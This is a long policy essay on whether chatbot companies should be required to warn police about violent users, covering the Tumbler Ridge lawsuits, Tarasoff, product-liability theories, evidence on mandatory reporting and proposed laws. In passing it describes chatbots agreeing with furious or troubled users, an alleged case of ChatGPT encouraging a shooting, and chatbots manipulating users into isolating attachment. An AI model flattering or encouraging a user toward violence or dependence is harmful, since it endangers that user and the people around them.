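OpenAI's best defence may be that it doesn't treat its users. In a 2021 case about sexual abuse in youth sport, California's Supreme Court held that anyone suing over a failure to protect them from a third party must normally establish a special relationship first. Courts can then use other considerations, such as how foreseeable the harm was, to narrow the duty but not to create it.

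Knowing about a danger isn't enough to create a duty to warn. The campus police in *Tarasoff* knew that a therapist, Moore, feared his patient would kill someone, and they had questioned the patient themselves. The court still held that they owed Tarasoff no duty to warn, because they had no special relationship with her or with the patient. OpenAI could argue that its reviewers were more like those officers than like Moore.

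The families could reply that OpenAI had a continuing relationship with the user, controlled her account and could close it. In 2018 the same court found that universities have a special relationship with their students, partly because students depend on their universities, which also control the classroom. Some people do depend on ChatGPT, but it is hard to call OpenAI's relationship with more than 900 million weekly users special when most of them want help with everyday tasks, such as writing a letter or finding a recipe. A court that wanted to extend the duty would probably limit it to users whose conversations the company had reviewed.

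Reviewers also lack a therapist's training, and chat reviewing is not a profession with standards a court could apply. Lior accepts that this could be an obstacle to a broad duty, because even trained therapists struggle to predict violence. A judge might use a company's own criteria instead, but then a company could protect itself by adopting lax ones. Mosk's version of the rule avoids the problem because it would apply only when the company had concluded that someone was in danger.

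In Tumbler Ridge, even that could be hard to establish. If some employees saw a real threat and their managers didn't, a court would have to decide whose view was the company's. Similarly, in *Tarasoff*, Moore wanted the patient committed and his superior overruled him. The court still let the failure-to-warn claim go ahead against both.

At a chatbot's scale, a duty to warn could hurt many people who pose no danger. In the earlier base-rate illustration, about 9,000 harmless users and 770 real planners remained each week after human review. A company required to report them all would report nearly 12 harmless people for each real planner. The *Tarasoff* judges accepted unnecessary warnings partly because a discreet warning to a potential victim does the patient little harm, but a user referred to the police can spend a night in jail and lose a job.

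Liability could push a company to report too many users, as some invented figures show. Suppose each report costs the company $500 and each killing it failed to prevent costs $5 million in damages. The company would save money by reporting anyone with more than a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing somebody. The calculation leaves out the harm to wrongly reported users, because they would find it difficult to sue a company that acted in good faith.

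The law is less harsh than this example, since a company that made a careful decision shouldn't be liable for getting it wrong. But the company can't know in advance what a jury will consider careful after children have died. Reporting more users would be an easy way to reduce its risk of liability.

Many violent messages also don't identify a victim. The duty fits the West Palm Beach case best, because the man wrote about one former girlfriend. It fits a school shooting much less well, and the California ruling on the released teenager suggests that OpenAI may have had no duty to warn families it couldn't have identified. Calling the police doesn't require a victim's name, so legislators could require companies to do that in such cases. Even when the victim's name is known, a company under the Stored Communications Act couldn't do everything a Californian therapist does, because the emergency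 exception doesn't let it send the messages to the victim.

A duty based on knowledge also gives companies a reason not to scan conversations for violence, since a company that never scanned would never learn about a dangerous user. Lior recognises this but expects courts to reject deliberate ignorance as a defence now that serious harm has occurred. Courts would then have to hold companies responsible for what they should have known, and companies would search more of their users' conversations to protect themselves. Lior warns that a broad duty could encourage surveillance and give governments access to sensitive information, possibly in breach of the Fourth Amendment.

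American law on child sexual abuse material offers a compromise by requiring companies to report what they find but expressly not requiring them to search. Many search anyway. OpenAI, for example, made 126,597 reports in six months. The fear that companies will stop looking may therefore be exaggerated, although the comparison is limited because a company that misses an image rarely faces a lawsuit over a death.

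Lior's proposal would probably be better if it were narrower. A company would have to tell the police if its reviewers had concluded that a user posed a serious danger to others, whether or not they knew the victim's name. Software flags alone wouldn't trigger the duty. This would stop a company from deciding that a threat was real and then not reporting it, though it wouldn't catch many more dangerous users, because OpenAI says it already reports such cases.

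### The Tumbler Ridge lawsuits

The seven lawsuits that families filed in April 2026 and the 30 that followed in September all accuse OpenAI of failing to act on what it knew. Global News' *Tumbler Ridge shooting survivors among 30 new plaintiffs suing OpenAI* reports 37 claims against the company and Sam Altman. Moon (2026), in *OpenAI faces lawsuit from British Columbia over Tumbler Ridge shooting*, reports that the province sued on 21 September over the failure to notify the authorities. According to Law360's *British Columbia Joins In Blaming OpenAI In School Shooting*, the province alleges that the company's leaders rejected an internal recommendation to tell the police.

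By then OpenAI had filed dozens of motions asking the court to dismiss the families' cases, arguing that the dispute belongs in British Columbia (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*). OpenAI wrote that the province's interest in understanding the tragedy "far outweighs" California's general interest in regulating companies based there. Three days after Weichel's report, the province itself chose to sue in California. That choice doesn't bind the judge, but it makes OpenAI's argument more awkward.

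Winning on this point wouldn't clear OpenAI of negligence, because the families could sue again in Canada. They might receive much less money there. Since 1978, Canada's Supreme Court has capped damages for pain and suffering at C$100,000 in that year's dollars.

OpenAI also denies that it had any duty to alert the police, according to IT之家's report on court papers unsealed on 7 December. If the judge agrees, claims based only on the company's failure to do so would be dismissed, even if it handled the account badly.

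If she disagrees, the families would still have to prove that the company's silence caused the deaths. In most negligence cases, that means showing that a report would more likely than not have prevented them. In the earlier example, four police steps each had a 70% chance of success, which gave an overall chance of 24%. For the overall chance to exceed 50%, each step would need a chance of more than 84%. The families could argue that a police visit might have prevented the attack in other ways, but this may be as hard to prove as the duty itself.

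Corley's order of 3 December was about whether to keep the chats sealed. She held that OpenAI had not shown compelling reasons to do so, and that a blanket request was "particularly inappropriate" when the press had already described many of the chats. She also refused the plaintiffs' request to hide possible sexual content involving a minor, because ChatGPT's responses to someone who said she was a minor with mental health problems are a central issue in the cases.

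Faisal (2026) reported on 7 December, in *Judge Orders OpenAI to Release Tumbler Ridge Shooter's ChatGPT Logs*, that OpenAI's legal responsibility was still undecided. The plaintiffs were due to file amended complaints the next day, quoting the chats at length. New complaints often lead to new motions to dismiss, so a ruling on the duty to warn could be months away.

### Suing over the product

Families can also argue that the chatbot itself was defective. This claim concerns what ChatGPT told the user, so it doesn't depend on whether OpenAI should have told the police.

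Under strict product liability, a manufacturer is responsible for injuries caused by a defective design even if it took reasonable care. In California, a plaintiff can prove a design defective by showing that the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, or a jury can weigh the design's risks against its benefits, often by comparing it with a safer design. Someone hurt by faulty brakes doesn't have to prove that the carmaker knew who was driving. Likewise, a plaintiff could win against a chatbot company whose staff had never read the user's messages. The plaintiff also doesn't need to show a special relationship, because the claim is that the company's own product caused the harm.

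| | Failure to warn the police or the victim | Defective product |
|---|---|---|
| What the company did wrong | It kept quiet about a dangerous user | It released a chatbot whose replies made harm more likely |
| Must it have known about this user? | Yes, or it should have known | No |
| Main legal obstacle | Showing that it had a duty | Showing that a chatbot counts as a product |
| What caused the harm | The lack of a police response | The chatbot's replies |

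Product law also uses the term "failure to warn", but there it means not telling customers that a product is dangerous. The complaint in *Gavalas v. Google* makes that claim and a claim of defective design, each under both strict liability and negligence. Neither claim requires Google to have had a duty to call the police.

OpenAI's 1,800 refusals in Tumbler Ridge are evidence that the design usually worked, so they would help it more against a product claim than against a claim over failing to warn anyone.

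In a lawsuit over the Florida State University shooting, a woman alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the attack. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that OpenAI has asked a federal court to dismiss the case, arguing that it couldn't have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn. This argument is good against a claim that OpenAI should have called the police, since no one has shown that a reviewer saw his messages, but weaker against a claim that ChatGPT's replies were themselves dangerous.

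Lior prefers a duty to warn over product claims, partly because courts haven't settled whether AI is a product and because nobody can fully explain why a model produced a particular reply. A company facing a product claim can also argue that the replies are protected speech, or that the attacker's own decision caused the deaths.

In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, who had become attached to a character on Character.AI. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of her claims proceed. The judge treated the app as a product for claims about its design, but not for claims about the ideas its characters expressed. She also declined, at that stage, to hold that the chatbot's output was protected speech. Character.AI and its co-defendant Google agreed to settle in January 2026, before a jury decided whether the design was defective.

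## Which responses to violent messages do more good than harm?

A police report probably does more good than harm when a reviewer has found a specific and credible plan, and more harm than good when the message is only angry. There is little evidence on the cases in between. Researchers have studied what happened after US states made therapists report threats, but OpenAI has not shown that any of its own measures reduces violence.

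### What happened when therapists had to warn

The closest thing to a test of mandatory reporting comes from psychotherapy. After *Tarasoff*, US states adopted rules on therapists' warnings in different years, with some requiring warnings and others only permitting them. *Doing Their Duty* (Edwards, 2014) used those differences to estimate that mandatory laws raised the homicide rate by 5%, or 0.4 deaths per 100,000 people.

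An earlier version of the study, in Edwards's doctoral thesis, *Adverse Consequences of Tort and Statutory Law* (2011), sets out the method. Between 1981 and 2003, states with a mandatory duty averaged 6.5 homicides a year per 100,000 people, and states with no such law averaged 17.7. That looks like proof that warnings save lives, but the two groups of states differ in many other ways. Edwards therefore compared each state with itself before and after its law, while allowing for changes across the whole country:

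log of homicide rate = a × (mandatory duty) + b × (permission to warn) + controls + state effect + year effect + error

The two law terms equal 1 in years when a state has that kind of law and 0 otherwise. The state effect accounts for lasting differences between states such as Louisiana and Vermont, and the year effect accounts for national trends. The controls include unemployment, police spending and suicide rates. The estimate of a was about 0.05, or roughly 5% more homicides under a mandatory duty. The estimate of b was too imprecise to show whether permission to warn made any difference.

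Edwards found no consistent link between the laws and car theft, larceny or robbery, so his result probably did not just reflect a general rise in crime. When he left out killings by strangers, the effect grew by about seven percentage points. He had expected this, since the duty normally applies only when a therapist can identify the victim.

The size of the effect is still hard to believe. Edwards cites British research in which people with recent contact with mental health services committed about 10% of homicides. If the American share were similar, killings by this group would have to rise by half to push the total up by 5%. Edwards points out that the laws could also affect people who avoided treatment because of them, which would make the necessary increase smaller, but still large. The estimate has also changed a lot. A January 2010 draft, whose abstract appears in Behar (2010), *Tarasoff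 Duty to Warn Increases Homicide Rate by 9%, after Enactment*, put the increase at about 9%.

Another weakness is timing, because about half of the states had adopted some rule by 1986, when crack cocaine was beginning to drive up killings in many cities. Edwards used drug deaths and cocaine arrests to allow for this, but accepts that good measures of crack use are scarce. Econometricians have since shown that his method can give misleading results when states adopt a law in different years and its effect changes over time. The study is therefore weak evidence that mandatory warnings lead to more deaths, though it is still a good reason not to assume that they save lives.

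### What people keep to themselves

Edwards suggests that patients stopped mentioning violent thoughts or gave up on therapy, and that some therapists turned risky patients away. He had no data on treatment, so he relied on surveys of therapists. In a 1978 survey, a quarter said patients had become more reluctant to discuss violent thoughts. In a 1993 survey, 60% thought patients were at least somewhat more reluctant to discuss sensitive information. These are therapists' impressions, and Edwards notes that therapists had a reason to exaggerate because the duty made them liable.

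Many clinicians share the worry. MDedge's *Mental health reporting laws* argues that people who already find it hard to seek help may stay away if they fear losing their rights for saying "the wrong thing". It also warns that reporting mandates can strain the patient-therapist relationship, on which successful treatment depends.

This argument applies only partly to chatbots, because people who stop confiding in ChatGPT lose a source of short-term comfort, not the effective treatment they might miss by avoiding a therapist. ChatGPT also sometimes agrees with users when it shouldn't. But people who can't afford a therapist may have nobody else to tell.

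The best evidence on how privacy affects confiding in chatbots is *The Impact of Security and Privacy Controls on Users' Emotional Engagement* (Kwesi, Cao and colleagues, July 2026), a survey of 354 American adults who used a chatbot for emotional or social support at least once a month. Each participant rated how four of nine privacy controls would each change their willingness to use a hypothetical chatbot.

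Participants rated options to delete a conversation or a whole account highest, though anonymous chats did about as well. The odds of a higher willingness rating were 69% lower for the option to keep conversations out of model training than for deletion, and the training option ranked last for making people feel protected. This was partly due to confusion, but the option also alerted many participants that their words could be used for training, which they hadn't considered. A notice that staff may call the police could have a similar effect.

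About a third of participants said that privacy controls, particularly deletion, would help them be more honest. About a third, including some of the same people, doubted that the controls would work as promised. One participant feared that too much honesty about mental health could lead to "the police showing up at your house". But the study didn't test a reporting policy, and its scenarios concerned anxiety, depression and relationship problems, not violent thoughts. People in distress may also behave differently from people filling in a survey.

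A stricter reporting law may achieve nothing if dangerous users stop mentioning their plans to chatbots. Suppose 100 people are planning an attack, 40 of them mention it to a chatbot, and the company reports a quarter of those, or ten, to the police. A new law then requires it to report half. If the planners mention their plans as often as before, the police hear about 20 of them. If half of those 40 keep quiet, the police still hear about only ten, and harmless users have become warier too.

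Automated reports of child abuse images have led to mistaken bans. Google reported the San Francisco father over photographs meant for a doctor, and he couldn't get his account back. The New York Times also described a father in Houston who couldn't recover his account, even though police had investigated him over similar pictures and cleared him. A law that makes companies report threats should therefore also make them reconsider a ban when the police find that the user did nothing wrong.

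### Responses that don't involve the police

The mildest response is a better reply, which Cheng's experiments tested only on everyday quarrels.

OpenAI announced stronger measures on 30 October 2026. According to Bot Mutiny, ChatGPT will be able to end a chat automatically when someone seems fixated on violence or on seriously harming another person. If it ends several chats for this reason, OpenAI may temporarily pause that person's account. ChatGPT will also give everyone less detail about past mass attacks and give teenagers less practical information about weapons. Teenagers will still be able to ask for help with calming a conflict or talking to an adult they trust.

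OpenAI said these measures would start to roll out within weeks, but published no test results and no count of chats ended or accounts paused. If a model has spent hours agreeing with a furious user, ending the chat is better than agreeing again. But the user can open a new chat, and he may feel that even the chatbot has rejected him.

Ending a chat by mistake can also do harm, even though nobody calls the police. A new mother who is terrified by thoughts of harming her baby may repeatedly ask for reassurance, which software could mistake for a fixation on violence. If ChatGPT ended the chat, that would seem to confirm her worst fear about herself. OpenAI could learn a lot by having clinicians review a sample of the chats its software ended.

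Alerts to parents or trusted contacts involve someone who knows the user. A mother can tell whether her son is quoting a film, and she can lock up a gun. But these alerts work only for people who have linked an account or named a contact, and an earlier investigation found that ChatGPT's suicide-risk alerts to parents had failed. When OpenAI introduced a separate mode for teenagers, Torney and Radesky approved of the idea in *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens* but asked for evidence that the protections work.

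The contact may also be the person the user is angry with. The alert would then warn a potential victim, but it could also provoke a confrontation. *No duty to warn in California* (2014) explains that therapists there can satisfy their duty through other protective steps if they believe a warning would make the patient more dangerous. A company that sends automatic alerts can't make that judgement unless a person reads the conversation first.

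A threat-assessment team can look into a user's life outside the chat. In a 2012 trial, Dewey Cornell and colleagues randomly assigned 40 schools in Virginia either to use a threat-assessment procedure or to carry on as before. At the schools using the procedure, students who made threats were more likely to receive counselling and less likely to get a long suspension. The trial covered only about 200 students, too few to show whether the procedure prevented serious attacks. To refer a user to such a team, a chatbot company would have to find out which school the user attends, and many adults aren't covered by a team at all.

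Police can respond without arresting anyone. Under a red-flag law, a judge can temporarily remove guns from someone who seems dangerous. Psychiatric News (2024) describes a study that compared Florida, which adopted such a law in 2018, with 19 states that had similar gun laws but no red-flag law. Between 2017 and 2021, the gun homicide rate rose from 4.51 to 5.28 per 100,000 people in Florida and from 4.50 to 6.85 in the other states. After adjusting for other differences, the researchers estimated that Florida's law had reduced gun homicides by 11%.

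Florida raised the minimum age for buying a rifle in the same year, so the red-flag law may not account for all of the improvement. Another study found that such laws had no significant effect on homicide. But it excluded any year in which a state had fewer than ten deaths, and *Racial and ethnic differences in the effects of state firearm laws* warns that this could have biased the result. Removing guns is still a promising response to a credible threat, because it makes a killing harder without giving the user a criminal record. In Florida, only the police can request a red-flag order, so a company would have to contact them first.

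### Why a ban is not enough

A ban stops a user from getting help with violence from one chatbot, but it does nothing about his anger or any weapons he has. It also stops the company from seeing what he writes, so its reviewers won't know if his vague threats later become a plan.

The user can still open another account, as the Tumbler Ridge attacker did, or move to a rival company that knows nothing about his earlier messages. He can also run a freely available model on his own computer, where no company reads his messages. If he relied on the chatbot for comfort, he has lost that comfort.

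A company that bans someone over violent messages should therefore decide at the same time whether anyone else needs to know. If the danger is too uncertain for a referral, a short suspension may be better than a permanent ban. The user would have a reason to come back to the same account, and a reviewer could check whether he had calmed down. But the company would be monitoring someone who may have done nothing wrong, so any extra monitoring should end after a fixed period.

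### What the new rules require

Canada's proposed law directly addresses police referrals but doesn't appear to require them. The Government of Canada's *Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act* (2026) would set safety requirements for social media and AI chatbot services and create a Digital Safety Commission to enforce them. The Canadian Press' *Feds’ AI bill good ‘first step’* (2026) reports that the bill includes crisis protocols for cases involving self-harm, suicide or violence.

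According to the Epoch Times' *Bill C-34’s AI provisions put privacy and access to information at risk*, section 58(1) would require each regulated chatbot company to give the commission a safety plan that includes any criteria it has for passing chats to the RCMP. A company with no criteria could apparently say so. The section refers to chats that show "a risk" that someone will kill or seriously injure another person. In the published extract, the danger doesn't have to be imminent and the user doesn't have to name a victim.

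The commission could later issue guidance on when companies should contact the police, according to GALA's *New digital safety regime raises the bar for social media platforms*. Osler's *Bill C-34 at a glance* indicates that companies wouldn't have to search for harmful content, although regulations could require them to block child abuse images. Torys (2026) lists chatbot behaviour that the bill treats as harmful, including encouraging acts that could kill or seriously injure someone, and manipulating users into an attachment that leads them to withdraw from other people.

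Companies that break the rules could face penalties of up to C$10 million or 3% of global revenue, whichever is greater, and criminal fines of up to C$20 million or 5% for the most serious offences (DLA Piper, 2026). Because the penalties are large and the description of risk is open-ended, a cautious company might report more users than the law requires.

These details could still change. The bill leaves dozens of important questions to later regulations (Geist, 2026, *Has the Government Read Its Own Bill?*). A House of Commons committee planned to start hearings in the week of 16 November. The bill was still before the committee on 5 December (MediaPolicy.ca, 2026, *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments*). Prime Minister Mark Carney said in September that Parliament would address AI safety in the autumn, but it was unclear whether he meant this bill or a new one (Karadeglija,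 2026, *Parliament to address AI safety, Carney says after Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT reports*).

American states have concentrated on companion apps and children. *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) lists laws already in force in New York, California and Hawaii, and nine more that take effect in 2027. The laws' common themes include crisis protocols and telling users that they are talking to an AI, but not reporting threats to the police. The Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) lists nearly 100 chatbot bills that state legislators introduced in 2026, and a reporting requirement may still appear in one of them.

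State rules may not last. A White House policy framework from March 2026 proposes that federal law override state AI laws, as Kwesi and colleagues note. In Europe, the Digital Services Act's duty to report threats to life is already in force, but it is unclear whether the duty covers chatbots.

### Who wants more reporting?

The Tumbler Ridge families argue in their lawsuits that OpenAI should have acted on what it knew. British Columbia's attorney general, Niki Sharma, welcomed Bill C-34 but wanted tougher rules, saying it fell short of what the province had asked for (The Canadian Press' *B.C. welcomes online safety bill, despite shortfalls, AG Niki Sharma says* (2026)).

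Civil-liberties advocates worry more about surveillance. The Epoch Times article warns that companies will read section 58(1) as encouragement to hand over private chats that the police would otherwise need a judge's permission to see. Jenin Younes, an American civil-liberties lawyer, is less absolute in the Dominican Republic Post's *The chatbot murder guide* (2026). She says that forcing companies to build a surveillance system is "probably a bridge too far", but that the worry about chatbots helping people carry out mass attacks is hard to dismiss. Her objection is strongest for companies that don't already scan their users' chats. OpenAI does, so requiring it to report what its reviewers find would add less surveillance.

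A report can give the police evidence they would otherwise lack, as in Brazil, or waste their time, as in South Korea. Many weak reports would leave the police less time for the serious ones.

Companies would rather set their own thresholds. OpenAI voluntarily reports users to the police but denies in court that it had any duty to do so. McQue (2026), in *How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country*, reports that technology companies are trying to shape state safety laws to exempt some of their main products. Voluntary reporting lets a company quickly change criteria that turn out to be wrong, but also quietly relax them when reviewing becomes expensive.

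Lior's proposal for a duty to warn falls between these positions. In another essay, *Should AIs be required to report a human user contemplating violence?*, she limits the duty to flagged cases that people have also reviewed, starting with the most serious and credible threats. This limit would exclude most of what angry people type.

### Three messages under three thresholds

Three invented users illustrate the effect of a threshold. The first writes, after a bad shift, that one of these days he will kill his manager. The second writes that he will kill his former wife at a family party in three weeks, that he has bought a gun for it, and that he has twice followed her home. The third is the new mother, who keeps picturing herself harming her baby and asks whether this makes her dangerous.

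A narrow threshold could copy Arizona's rule for therapists, which Edwards quotes. That rule requires an explicit threat of imminent death or serious injury to an identifiable victim, from someone who seems to have the intent and ability to carry it out. Connecticut also limits therapists' disclosures to imminent risks, according to Mondaq's *Tarasoff, obsessive compulsive disorder and the duty to warn*. A middle threshold would apply when a human reviewer concludes that the danger is serious and credible, even if it isn't imminent. A broad threshold would cover any risk of death or serious injury.

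| Message | Narrow | Middle | Broad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Angry remark about a manager | No report | No report | Possible report |
| Plan to kill a former wife | Perhaps no report until the party is close | Report | Report |
| Intrusive thoughts about a baby | No report | No report, if the reviewer recognises them | Possible report |

The broad threshold gets the plan reported at once but puts the two harmless users at risk of a police visit. Narrowing it protects them but may delay the report that matters most. The mother's case also shows why reviewers need training whatever the threshold.

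Some invented numbers illustrate the trade-off. Suppose a company receives 100,000 angry remarks, 100 specific plans and 10,000 descriptions of intrusive thoughts, each from a different person. Ten of the people who made angry remarks and 30 of those with plans will attack somebody, but none of those with intrusive thoughts will. Under the narrow threshold, the company reports only the 20 plans set to happen soonest, and six of those 20 people will attack somebody. Under the middle threshold, it reports every plan and, by mistake, 0.1% of the other messages. Under the broad threshold, it reports every plan and half of the other messages.

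| Threshold | People reported | Future attackers among them | Others among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 20 | 6 | 14 |
| Middle | 210 | 30 | 180 |
| Broad | 55,100 | 35 | 55,065 |

Moving from the narrow threshold to the middle one identifies 24 more future attackers and exposes 166 more people who would never have attacked anyone, or about seven for each attacker. Moving from the middle threshold to the broad one identifies only five more attackers and exposes almost 11,000 other people for each. These figures also assume that nobody changes what they type. If the broad threshold led one in seven of the 35 attackers to keep quiet, the company would identify no more of them than under the middle one.
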